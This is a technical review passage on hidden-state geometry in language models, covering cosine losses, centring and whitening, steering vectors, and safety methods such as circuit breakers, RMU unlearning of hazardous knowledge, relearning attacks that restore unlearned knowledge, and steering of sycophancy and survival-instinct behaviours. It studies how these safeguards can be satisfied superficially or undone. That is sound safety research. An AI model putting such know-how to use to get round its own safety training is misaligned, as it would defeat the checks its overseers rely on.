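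Over the full training stage, the raw cosine between unrelated multiple-choice states fell from 0.993 to 0.48, and accuracy on reworded questions rose from 75.7% to 85.9%. But the same stage also trained the model on reworded questions and simply trained it for longer. Ding and colleagues therefore ran a control with two runs of 400 updates. Both started from the same weights and used identical batches, but the alignment terms had a weight of 0 in one run and 0.004 in the other. (The weight is so small because, at equal weights, the alignment gradient was typically about 129 times as large as the gradient of the main loss.)

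Retrieval found the right answer content for 56.6% of held-out questions with the alignment terms on and 2.3% without them. For matching images with their descriptions, the rates were 39.1% and 1.6%. All the candidates came from the same data source, so recognising the source was not enough to find the right match. The control rules out the extra data and training as explanations for these gains, but it doesn't show whether the accuracy gain on reworded questions has the same cause.

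The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of centring from that of contrast, since one run used both and the other used neither. Contrast alone might have been enough, because it tends to shrink a shared offset, although the signal would have been weak at first. The raw gap between true and unrelated question-answer pairs is 0.007, which, divided by $\tau$, makes the true partner only about 7% more likely than another text. Centring raises the gap to 0.25, which makes the true partner about 12 times as likely. A much smaller $\tau$ might have strengthened the signal as much without centring.

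Centring without contrast could also fail if training moved every hidden state to one of two points, one for long texts and one for short texts. Partners of similar length would then have a centred cosine of 1, and the loss would be 0 even though the states encoded only length. A contrastive loss penalises this arrangement because a long text is no closer to its partner than to any other long text. Two more runs, one with centring alone and one with contrast alone, would show how much each contributes.

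### Plain cosine on correct solutions

Hidden-Align, a method by Wang and colleagues, seems to work without centring or contrast. During reinforcement learning, the model writes ten solutions to each mathematics problem. The method adds a loss, with a weight of 0.001, equal to 1 minus the average cosine between the last-layer states of the correct solutions, taken at the token just before the marker that introduces the final answer. Compared with the same reinforcement learning without this loss, average accuracy on eight tests rose from 37.4% to 41.2% in Qwen3-1.7B, from 52.0% to 58.2% in Qwen3-4B and from 60.3% to 65.7% in Qwen3-14B.

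The cosines here start at about 0.84, so the loss can fall by 0.16, about 30 times as much as for Bongard's multiple-choice pairs. The last-layer state also directly determines the model's next-token probabilities, so erasing the differences between states would change what the model writes, and probably its reward. Ding and colleagues make a similar argument about language models trained with a next-token loss. Bongard's answers, by contrast, depend on its marker state only through a projection to 256 dimensions, which constrains the rest of the state much less.

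Wang and colleagues also tried other losses on Qwen3-4B, and the results help show whether a growing offset could explain the gains. The averages below cover four of the eight tests.

| Added loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| Pull correct solutions together | 49.7% |
| Pull all solutions together, right or wrong | 42.6% |
| Push all solutions apart | 45.3% |
| Push correct and incorrect solutions apart | 41.2% |

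A larger offset would lower the loss in the third row just as well as in the second, so if that were the source of the improvement, pulling all the solutions together should have helped about as much. The same comparison counts against the possibility that the loss only makes the model more certain to write the answer marker, which is the next token in every solution, and not more certain of its answer. Wrong solutions contain the marker too, so pulling all the solutions together should have had the same effect.

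The fourth row is harder to explain, because pushing all the states apart shouldn't raise accuracy by 3.6 points if agreement between them is what helps. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The gain is also confined to a narrow range of settings. It shrinks to 2 points at half the weight, becomes a loss of 1.3 points at five times the weight, and never exceeds 2.5 points at any of the four earlier layers they tried. It would also help to measure the cosine between correct solutions to *different* problems. If it rose as much as the cosine between correct solutions to the same problem, most of the alignment would be a change common to all texts.

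### A collapse without any cosine loss

A next-token loss doesn't always keep hidden states distinct. *CoRoVA* (Cherniuk, Sushko and colleagues, 2026) studied code completion, where a model does better if it receives relevant snippets from other files. To save time, the researchers compressed each snippet into one vector with an existing encoder. A small network, the projector, then converted that vector into an input for the language model. They trained only the projector.

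In the first training attempts, the projector often collapsed, and almost all of its outputs pointed the same way, even though no loss rewarded similarity. The encoder's vectors for the same snippets had cosines spread between 0 and 1. The language model can often predict the missing line from the surrounding file alone, so the next-token loss probably did little to keep the projector's outputs for different snippets distinct. In Hidden-Align, by contrast, the model computes its next prediction from the same state that the loss aligns.

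The remedy in CoRoVA is still a cosine loss, but with different targets. For a batch of $B$ snippets, it compares the full table of cosines between the encoder's vectors with the same table for the projector's outputs:

$$\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(\cos(e_i, e_j) - \cos(p_i, p_j)\right)^2.$$

Collinear outputs now have a high loss because many of the target cosines are low. But the targets are raw cosines, so if the encoder's vectors had a large shared offset, the loss would train the projector to reproduce it.

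Preventing the collapse recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The language model completed 46.0% of lines exactly without snippets, but 38.6% with snippets from a projector trained on the next-token loss alone. Adding the cosine loss raised this to 42.3%. Accuracy exceeded that of the model without snippets only when Cherniuk and colleagues also rewarded correct completions, which raised it to 47.7%. The reward alone gave 40.6%. They list no run with the next-token loss and the reward but without the cosine loss, so we don't know how much the cosine loss contributes to the 47.7%.

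In these experiments, the starting cosine seems to matter less than whether another part of training depends on differences between states. If one does, as in Hidden-Align, a plain cosine loss can be safe. Otherwise, the loss itself has to penalise similarity between unrelated texts.

### Circuit breakers and the shared offset

Safety training often aims at the opposite result. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from producing harmful text by making their hidden states on such text unlike the original ones. If $h_0$ is the original model's hidden state and $h$ is the trained model's, the loss on harmful text is

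$$\max(0, \cos(h, h_0)).$$

The first loss, $\max(0, \cos(h, h_0))$, reaches 0 once the two states are at right angles, and the maximum keeps training from pushing the cosine below 0. On ordinary text, a second loss penalises the distance $|h - h_0|$, and its share of the total grows during training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten tests, nine of which used an attack meant to defeat the model's safeguards. Its score on a test of conversation barely changed (8.05 to 8.00 out of 10).

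The loss itself doesn't require any change in content. In the earlier example, with an offset $m$ of length 10 and content $s$ of length 1, erasing the offset alone lowered the cosine to 0.10. A tiny further step completes the job. If the new state is $h = s - 0.01\,m$, then

$$h \cdot h_0 = (s - 0.01\,m)\cdot(s + m) = 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = 0.$$

The loss is now exactly 0, and the content is completely intact.

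This inference from the formula shows what the loss permits, but training may do something else. The second loss protects the offset on ordinary text, so the model would have to distinguish harmful text from ordinary text and remove the offset only on harmful text. Removing it could also be enough to stop harmful output. In the example, the hidden state becomes ten times shorter, so the next rescaling step would make the content ten times larger than later layers normally receive. The low compliance rate that Zou and colleagues found is therefore expected whether training changed the content or only the offset. To distinguish these, one could measure how much of the change in the hidden states lies along the original mean, and test whether a probe on centred states still detects the original content.

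### Random targets that resemble one another

Zou and colleagues also tried pushing harmful states toward a fixed random vector, but found that the length of the vector needed a lot of tuning. That approach comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions to measure hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and developed a method to remove such knowledge. The method is now called RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

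$$|h(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u|^2 + \alpha\,|h(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}})|^2,$$

where $u$ is a random vector of length 1, $c$ is usually 6.5, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly training preserves other knowledge. In Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 28.8%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.

The target is less random than it sounds. To make $u$, one draws each coordinate uniformly between 0 and 1 and then rescales the vector. No coordinate is ever negative, so two independent targets have an expected cosine of about

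$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[u_i]^2}{\mathbb{E}[u_i^2]} = \frac{(1/2)^2}{1/3} = 0.75,$$

and in thousands of dimensions nearly every pair comes very close to that figure. The targets have a shared offset of their own. About three quarters of each one's squared length lies along the vector whose coordinates are all equal. If the coordinates could be negative as often as positive, the expected cosine would be 0.

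Repeating an experiment with several random targets therefore varies the target much less than one might assume. This may not matter for removing knowledge, since in the earlier Zephyr-7B experiment a truthfulness direction removed nearly as much as a random target did. But that experiment also showed that the target can affect other behaviour. If the component shared by all these targets has side effects, they would appear in every run and look like unavoidable effects of unlearning.

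The effect should also differ between architectures. GPT-2 subtracts the average of a hidden state's coordinates before each layer's computation, which would remove the common component. Zephyr-7B only divides the hidden state by its overall size, so the component remains.

### When the hidden states are longer than the target

RMU's loss is a squared distance, so it depends on the length of the hidden states as well as their direction. Dang and colleagues applied RMU at different layers of Zephyr-7B with $c$, the length of the target vector, fixed at 6.5. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the hidden states for the text to be forgotten started out shorter than 6.5 and grew toward that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, and their length didn't change.

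Suppose a hidden state $h$ has length 65 and is at right angles to the target $c\,u$. The gradient of the squared distance is proportional to $h - c\,u$. With $c = 6.5$, the gradient's component along the target is only about 10% of its length. The rest shortens the state, so the loss now mainly shrinks hidden states instead of rotating them. Shrinking them has little effect because the next layer rescales them anyway.

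Dang and colleagues' variant, Adaptive RMU, replaces $c$ with a multiple of the original hidden state's length, typically 5. In the same example, the target then has length 325 and 98% of the gradient lies along it. At layer 7, Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions to 23.7%, compared with RMU's 28.8%, but also lowered general-knowledge accuracy by another 1.8 points. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, it reduced biology accuracy by a further 15.6% compared with RMU.

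The variant makes the target depend on whatever determines a hidden state's length, including massive activations. Dang and colleagues define the hidden state of a text as the average over its tokens. If the first token's hidden state has length 3,000, as in LLaMA2-7B, it adds a vector of length 5.9 to the average for a 512-token text and a vector of length 30 to the average for a 100-token text. The short text's target could then be several times longer than the long text's, regardless of their content. Leaving the first token out of the length calculation would avoid this.

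### A single word can trigger forgetting

Some failures of these losses come from the training texts rather than the geometry. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong answer in general-knowledge questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the texts to be forgotten. They left the right answer in place, and the questions were otherwise unrelated to those texts. Relative to the original model, Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell by 19.0% after RMU and by 30.2% after Adaptive RMU. Longer target vectors made accuracy fall further.

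The models had evidently learned to respond to particular words as well as to hazardous knowledge. The texts to be forgotten were about biology and cybersecurity, and those to be retained were from Wikipedia, so a word common in one set and rare in the other could distinguish them nearly as well as the subject itself.

Losses on hidden states are not especially prone to this. Dang, Hoang and colleagues also tested six unlearning methods that act on the model's output probabilities, and these lost 43.3% on average. Correcting for offsets or outliers would not fix the imbalance between the two sets of texts. Using more varied retained texts, including harmless ones that mention the same terms, would address it more directly.

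### Changes along the dominant components

Further training can often bring back knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, argue that geometry is the reason. They split the activations of the feed-forward blocks in Llama-3.1-8B into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along the few components that accounted for most of the variation, and retraining on related material often reversed more than 90% of that change. Retraining reversed much less of the change along the minor components.

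Their theory, which treats training as approximately linear, predicts that retraining reverses a share

$$1 - \exp(-k\,\sigma^2\,T)$$

of the change along a component with variance $\sigma^2$ after $T$ steps, where $k$ is a constant. When a dominant component has recovered by 90%, a component with a hundredth of its variance has recovered by only 2.3%.

The claim that unlearning leaves minor components largely unchanged is less clear. According to the same theory, the average squared change along each component is roughly proportional to its variance. If a component with a standard deviation of 10 changes by 5, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes by about 0.05, which is also half a standard deviation. The minor components change little in absolute terms because their variance is small.

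A better test is whether protecting the dominant components makes unlearning last. Xiao and colleagues removed the mean direction and the top principal components from the hidden states before computing the loss, which they call minor component unlearning. They applied this method to RMU and to a relative of the circuit-breaker loss that pushes the outputs of feed-forward blocks to be orthogonal to the original outputs. They also combined it with the filter from the paper on collapsing irrelevant representations, which removes dominant components from the weight updates. The table gives accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge after retraining, so lower is better.

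| Loss and subject | Loss alone | Minor components | Filtered updates | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, cybersecurity | 54.6% | 53.9% | 50.5% | 43.3% |
| RMU, biology | 49.8% | 48.7% | 47.6% | 39.5% |
| Right angles, cybersecurity | 55.8% | 52.0% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| Right angles, biology | 58.8% | 57.5% | 29.7% | 26.4% |

The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology. Changing the loss alone helped by at most 3.8 points, a small gain if the loss's emphasis on dominant components is the main reason unlearning fails. Filtering the updates helped the right-angle loss far more. One explanation is that a loss restricted to minor components can still change shared weights in ways that move the dominant components. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't strictly confine the weight updates.

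With filtering in place, the choice of components does seem to matter. On cybersecurity, removing the top 32 directions gave 31.6% after retraining. Removing 32 middle components gave 36.9% and removing 32 random directions gave 37.6%, both about the same as removing none (37.2%).

These experiments also come closest to testing the inference about circuit breakers. The right-angle loss is

$$\max\left(0, \frac{h \cdot h_0}{|h_0|^2}\right),$$

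which no longer falls when training merely lengthens $h$ with an unrelated vector, but which still falls if training removes a shared offset. Taking the mean direction out of the loss closes off that route. If training had been lowering the loss mostly through the offset, this should have made unlearning more durable.

Removing the mean apparently helped on biology. Accuracy after retraining, where lower is better, was 26.4% when Xiao and colleagues removed the mean along with the principal components, and 35.4% when they removed only the principal components. On cybersecurity the two versions scored 31.6% and 31.7%. The nine-point benefit on biology could be partly chance, because small changes in the number of directions removed also shifted accuracy by large amounts. Removing the mean and one principal component gave 36.7% on biology, worse than leaving every direction in (29.7%), while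 removing the mean and three components gave 24.3%. The tests also used the outputs of feed-forward blocks, whose offset may differ from that of the residual stream.

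## Corrections and how well they work

Some corrections have no effect on the method people use them with. Centring, for example, changes cosines but not a difference in means. It therefore helps to know what each correction removes and assumes.

### Centring, standardisation and whitening

Let $\mu$ be the mean hidden state over some reference texts, $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of coordinate $i$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix.

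| Correction | Formula | What it removes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | $h - \mu$ | A shared offset | The texts in question have the same mean as the reference texts |
| Standardisation | $(h_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$ | Unequal variances too | A coordinate's variance is unrelated to its importance |
| Whitening | $W(h-\mu)$, with $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$ | Correlations too | Every direction deserves equal weight |

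In this example, hidden states have two coordinates. The first is an outlier dimension with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. The second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them is 0.8. Two texts, A and B, compare as follows.

| Version | Text A | Text B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | (40, 2) | (40, −1) | 0.997 |
| Centred | (10, 2) | (10, −1) | 0.956 |
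| Standardised | (1, 2) | (1, −1) | −0.316 |
| Whitened | (1.58, −1.58) | (0, 3.16) | −0.707 |

Centring barely helps because the outlier still varies ten times as much as the other coordinate. Standardisation gives equal weight to the second coordinate, where the texts differ. Whitening separates the texts further because the two coordinates usually rise together, so text B is unusual in being high in one and low in the other. Which cosine is best depends on how much of the meaning each coordinate carries. If the outlier carried most of it, 0.956 would be the best answer.

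If the correlation is raised to 0.98, the standardised coordinates are nearly copies of each other, and the small difference between them may be only noise. Two texts with standardised values (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) then have a cosine of 0.98. Whitening divides their shared part by 1.41 and their difference by 0.14, so if the difference is noise, it grows tenfold relative to the content. The cosine falls to 0.005. *An Educated Guess* (2026), which uses whitening to estimate gradients, gives the same warning about directions with almost no variance.

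The usual remedy is to add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance along each principal component before dividing. In the example, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ brings the cosine back up to 0.70, while $\varepsilon = 0.001$ brings it only to 0.03, so the constant has to suit the scale of the noise. As *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) points out, many matrices $W$ whiten the same data, but they differ only by a rotation, which leaves every cosine unchanged.

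None of the three corrections improves a difference in means $\delta$ for steering. In standardised coordinates the difference is $\delta_i/\sigma_i$, but adding it to the model's own hidden states requires multiplying by $\sigma_i$ again, which gives back $\delta_i$. The same is true of whitening, though whitening can help with detection. The dot product of a whitened hidden state with the whitened difference is $\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$, which is Fisher's score, apart from a constant, if $\Sigma$ is the within-group covariance.

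### Whitening in tests of word associations

Standardisation brought cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in the 2021 measurements. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) examined how whitening affects the Word Embedding Association Test, which people use to draw social conclusions. The test compares cosines between groups of words, for instance to see whether musical instruments are closer than weapons to pleasant words. Ono, Ross and Saiki ran ten standard tests on seven models, before and after whitening with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. They also checked how well cosines agreed with human similarity ratings, using rank correlations on WordSim-353 for words and STS-B for sentences.

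| Model | Mean cosine before | Tests whose significance changed | Agreement on words | Agreement on sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 5 of 10 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 1 | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 5 | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| RoBERTa, contrastive training | 0.475 | 3 | 0.536 → 0.532 | 0.845 → 0.811 |
| BERT, contrastive training | 0.386 | 4 | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.840 → 0.786 |
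| GloVe | 0.192 | 1 | 0.477 → 0.586 | 0.560 → 0.599 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 3 | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.707 → 0.684 |

Of the 22 associations that changed, 12 stopped being significant and 10 became significant. Some effects reversed. Before whitening, GPT-2 seemed to link weapons more than instruments with pleasant words (effect size −0.87), and afterwards the effect was 1.05 in the expected direction.

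For GPT-2, the whitened results are probably better, because agreement with human ratings improved greatly on both kinds of text. The evidence for preferring the whitened results is much weaker for word2vec, where the results of three tests changed but agreement with both sets of ratings fell slightly. Eight of the 12 associations that disappeared came from tests of racial bias, which have no independent correct answer. A smaller measured bias after whitening could mean that the raw figure was inflated, or that whitening shrank a direction that carried a real association.

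RoBERTa's single change shows that the mean cosine poorly predicts whether such a test needs correcting. This may be because the effect size is a difference between average cosines divided by their standard deviation, so an offset that shrinks all the cosines by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Only geometry that affects some words more than others can change the result. Ono and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they also suspect that the position of the test words relative to the dominant directions matters.

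### Removing the top components

Whitening shrinks high-variance directions and enlarges the rest. An older method deletes the top few and leaves the others alone, which avoids magnifying noise. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, subtract the mean and then remove the first $D$ principal components $u_i$:

$$h' = (h - \mu) - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \big(u_i \cdot (h - \mu)\big)\,u_i.$$

Their printed algorithm projects the uncentred vector in the last term, which would leave a new constant offset along the removed components. The restatement in *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) projects the centred vector, as above.

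The method assumes that the top components contain nothing relevant to the comparison. Mu and Viswanath support this by showing that the first two components of their word vectors follow word frequency. They suggest removing a number of components $D$ equal to about a hundredth of the number of coordinates, so 3 for vectors with 300. In word2vec and GloVe, removal improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons. In the other, GloVe's agreement on a small test from 1965 fell from 0.770 to 0.744.

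Accuracy on analogies (such as "man is to king as woman is to queen") rose by only 0.4%. Mu and Viswanath attribute the small gain to analogies already using differences between vectors, since subtraction cancels part of what the method removes. For the same reason, steering vectors built as differences should benefit less than raw cosines.

Removing the top directions from text embeddings appears to help cosine similarity mainly when a single coordinate holds more than 1% of the total variance. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared cosine with 18 other similarity measures on 19 text encoders, models that turn a text into a single vector. In the nine encoders above that threshold, the best alternative beat cosine by 0.055 in rank correlation with human labels, compared with 0.001 in the other ten. Projecting out the top directions restored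 most of what cosine had lost in the first group and changed little in the second.

The largest coordinate's share of the variance had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the gain from switching measures, so it is a quick first check. It also correctly predicts that switching won't help multilingual BERT. That model's last layer has a high mean cosine, but Hämmerl and colleagues found no dominant coordinate there, and the alternative measures didn't help it in Parupudi's tests. As Parupudi acknowledges, removing the top directions also removes anything else they contain, so the experiment doesn't prove that uneven variance alone is the cause. The risk of removing useful information is greater for steering, since a few large coordinates seemed to produce most of the effect of Roh and colleagues' steering vectors.

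### Mean-centring a steering vector

Centring does matter when a steering vector comes from one set of texts with nothing to subtract. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each hidden state from a target dataset as

$$h_i = \alpha_i f + b + n_i,$$

where $f$ is the behaviour's direction, $b$ is the shared offset and $n_i$ is everything else. Averaging gives roughly $\alpha f + b$, and subtracting the mean over general text removes $b$:

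$$v = \mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{general}}.$$

Mean-centring is a difference in means with general text as the negative examples. It assumes that the terms $n_i$ average to zero, which fails if the target texts share a topic, format or length that general text lacks. It therefore corrects a fault in the geometry without correcting faults in the examples. Xenos and colleagues also centre their vectors, by subtracting the average over all concepts, but their vector from topic-skewed examples still pointed along the planted topic. Tail subtraction, which matches the end of each prompt, removes more than centring does.

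Jorgensen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with uncentred averages in GPT-2 XL. They averaged hidden states over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories and looked up the words that each average promoted most. The three lists were identical: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

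Jorgensen and colleagues also measured steering on six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. At layer 15, average accuracy was 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French. Centring helped at most layers, including the best one. They had expected the biggest gains where anisotropy was strongest, but differences in anisotropy between layers didn't seem to predict the gain.

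Rescaling might explain this. Suppose the offset makes up nearly all of a hidden state's length, and steering adds the uncentred vector $b + f$ to the state $b + s$ with strength $\alpha$. The sum is

$$(1+\alpha)\,b + s + \alpha f,$$

which the next layer's rescaling divides by about $1 + \alpha$. The behaviour's component ends up multiplied by $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so it never reaches its full size however strong the steering, while the existing content shrinks. A centred vector has no such ceiling. The ceiling is the same whether the offset is 10 or 100 times as long as the content, so further anisotropy would make little difference once the offset dominates. Centring would then help most where the behaviour needs a strong push, which could vary by layer and task for other reasons.

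A later experiment fits this account. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, multiply the hidden state by a matrix instead of adding a vector:

$$h' = \beta\,C h, \qquad C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1},$$

where $R$ is the average of $h h^\top$ over the task's examples, and here $\alpha$ is a setting that controls how much the matrix $C$, called a conceptor, lets through. Along a direction where the examples have an average squared size of $\lambda$, the conceptor multiplies the hidden state by $\lambda/(\lambda + \alpha^{-2})$. It keeps directions in which the task's hidden states are large and shrinks the others. The table gives accuracy in GPT-J.

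| Task | Adding a vector | With mean-centring | Conceptor | With mean-centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| Capitalising a word | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% | 91.9% |

Centring adds 14.7 points on average to vector addition but only 1.3 to conceptors. Conceptors gain less because they don't put a second copy of the offset into the hidden state. Each figure is the best over all layers and settings, so the table doesn't show how reliable either method is at a typical layer. The added vectors were also one-class means, and a vector from matched pairs would have been a harder test for conceptors.

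### Anthropic's emotion vectors

A recent recipe combines three corrections. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions representing 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The model wrote 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. For each story they averaged the hidden states from the 50th token onward. They then averaged over stories, subtracted the mean over all emotions, and projected out the top principal components $u_i$ of hidden states from emotionally neutral text:

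$$v_e = \mu_e - \bar\mu, \qquad v_e' = v_e - \sum_i (u_i \cdot v_e)\,u_i.$$

They removed enough components to explain half of the neutral text's variance.

Sofroniew and colleagues start at token 50 because the emotion should be apparent by then. In models with massive activations, starting there would also leave out the first token and usually the first full stop. Subtracting the mean over emotions removes the shared offset and whatever all the stories have in common. The dataset uses each topic equally often for every emotion, so the subtraction should also cancel most topic differences. The last step removes directions that vary a lot in neutral text, on the assumption that they have little to do with emotion.

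Sofroniew and colleagues report a comparison for only one step of the recipe, the projection. It reduced some fluctuations from token to token, but their qualitative findings also held with the unprojected vectors, so it seems to be a refinement and not essential. How much the other two steps contribute is unknown, although the algebra suggests that subtracting the mean matters most, since otherwise all 171 vectors would contain the same offset.

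None of the three steps removes differences in vocabulary. The instructions banned naming the emotion, but a story about grief can still mention a funeral. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this with new stories and averages of static word vectors, which ignore context. The averages reproduced most of the evidence that emotions can be decoded from the stories, including on new topics and with the emotion word banned. Successful decoding therefore can't rule out that Claude's vectors track only vocabulary, though this result doesn't show that they do.

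Better evidence comes from prompts whose wording barely changes. With the prompt "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", the fear vector responded more as the dose became dangerous. Steering also provides evidence, since adding the "blissful" vector raised the model's preference for the steered activities by 212 points on a chess-style rating scale, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

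Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the full recipe in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, again without separating the steps. The vectors identified the intended emotion in 9 of 12 scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it. But steering had the opposite effect from the one in Claude, where adding emotions that correlated with preference also raised it (a correlation of 0.85 across emotions). In Llama, the correlation was −0.96. Hong attributes the reversal to Llama suppressing unsafe activities when steered toward positive emotions. The changes in Llama were tiny, between about −5 and +1 rating points.

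### Calibrating the scores

When the only problem is that cosines from different models mean different things, one can leave the vectors alone and correct the score. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, fitted increasing functions that translate each encoder's cosine $s$ into a human similarity rating between 0 and 1. The simplest is

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}},$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted on 5,749 rated sentence pairs. The other two were a more flexible three-parameter curve and a free step function.

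Before calibration, pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 in one encoder and 0.189 in another. Of the pairs that scored at least 0.8, between 29.0% and 73.4% were truly similar, depending on the encoder. After calibration, this share ranged from 78.9% to 85.9% on new pairs, and all three calibration functions worked about equally well. Calibrated scores no longer matched human ratings on two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions, but scores from different encoders remained comparable.

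Calibrating similarity scores with a strictly increasing function can't change the order in which any two pairs rank. This makes calibration safe, but it also means calibration can't remove the influence of a surface statistic. If a shared offset makes long texts look more similar than short ones, they will still look more similar after calibration.

### Editing a vector by meaning

The corrections so far use statistics such as means and variances to decide what to remove. With a sparse autoencoder, people can instead choose what to remove based on its meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of tens of thousands, each with its own direction and often a recognisable meaning.

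Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, used one to clean differences in means built from only 50 pairs in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A language model read a description of each feature that was more active in the positive examples and judged whether it was relevant to the behaviour. They then computed

$$v' = \alpha_1 v - \alpha_2 v_{\text{noise}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{useful}},$$

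where $v_{\text{noise}}$ combines the irrelevant features and $v_{\text{useful}}$ adds relevant ones that the small sample had missed.

| Behaviour | No steering | Difference in means | Refined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2% | 20% | 34% |
| Corrigibility | 88% | 86% | 98% |
| Hallucination | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| Short-sightedness | 24% | 34% | 44% |
| Survival instinct | 72% | 78% | 88% |

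The refined vector was better every time, which is encouraging. But each percentage comes from only 50 questions, so the average gain over the plain difference is between five and six questions. Wang and colleagues also tuned three weights and the number of added features separately for each behaviour. They report that over 93.6% of the features in the original vectors were irrelevant, but those features might still make up a small part of the vector, because the percentage is based on the number of features rather than their contribution to the vector's length.

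The formula for $v_{\text{noise}}$ also seems to subtract the wrong amounts. It weights each irrelevant feature by its average activity in the positive examples, not by how much that activity differs between the positive and negative examples. Suppose one irrelevant feature has an activity of 5.0 in the positive examples and 4.9 in the negative ones, and another has 1.0 and 0. The difference in means contains 0.1 of the first and 1.0 of the second. Subtracting enough to remove the second would also subtract 5.0 of the first, leaving −4.9 of it in the vector. Weighting by the differences would avoid this.

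In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) match each token's hidden state in the positive texts with the nearest one in the negative texts, subtract, and train a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. They found that a vector meant to represent unsafe answers also contained directions for refusing requests, and that removing those directions changed the model's behaviour in the targeted way. However, they match hidden states by raw cosine similarity. In a layer where a few coordinates determine the similarity ranking, the nearest hidden state might match in position or punctuation more than in context, so centring or standardising the hidden states first would be a sensible precaution.

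Both methods depend on someone recognising the unwanted part. Contrastive Covariance Steering doesn't, but it needs examples of other concepts.

### Evidence that anisotropy is harmless or useful

Several results count against the idea that models would be better with even, centred hidden states. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Ait-Saada and Nadif that making text vectors more isotropic doesn't necessarily improve clustering, and suggests that the best level of isotropy may depend on the task.

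A small example shows how whitening could make clustering worse. Suppose texts form two clusters, centred at 5 and −5 in the first coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1 within each cluster in both coordinates. The first coordinate's overall standard deviation is 5.1, so whitening moves the cluster centres from 10 apart to 2 apart and leaves the spread in the second coordinate at 1. Whitening shrinks the distance between the clusters because that distance was the main source of variance. The same would happen to a concept that strongly separates the reference texts.

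Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, changed isotropy during training. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, three related models, on nine language tasks with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(1 - \text{IsoScore}^\star),$$

where IsoScore* is near 1 if the variance is equal in all directions and near 0 if one direction dominates. A negative $\lambda$ makes the hidden states *less* isotropic. With negative values, scores were higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 combinations of model and task, lower in five and tied in one. Raising isotropy tended to lower performance.

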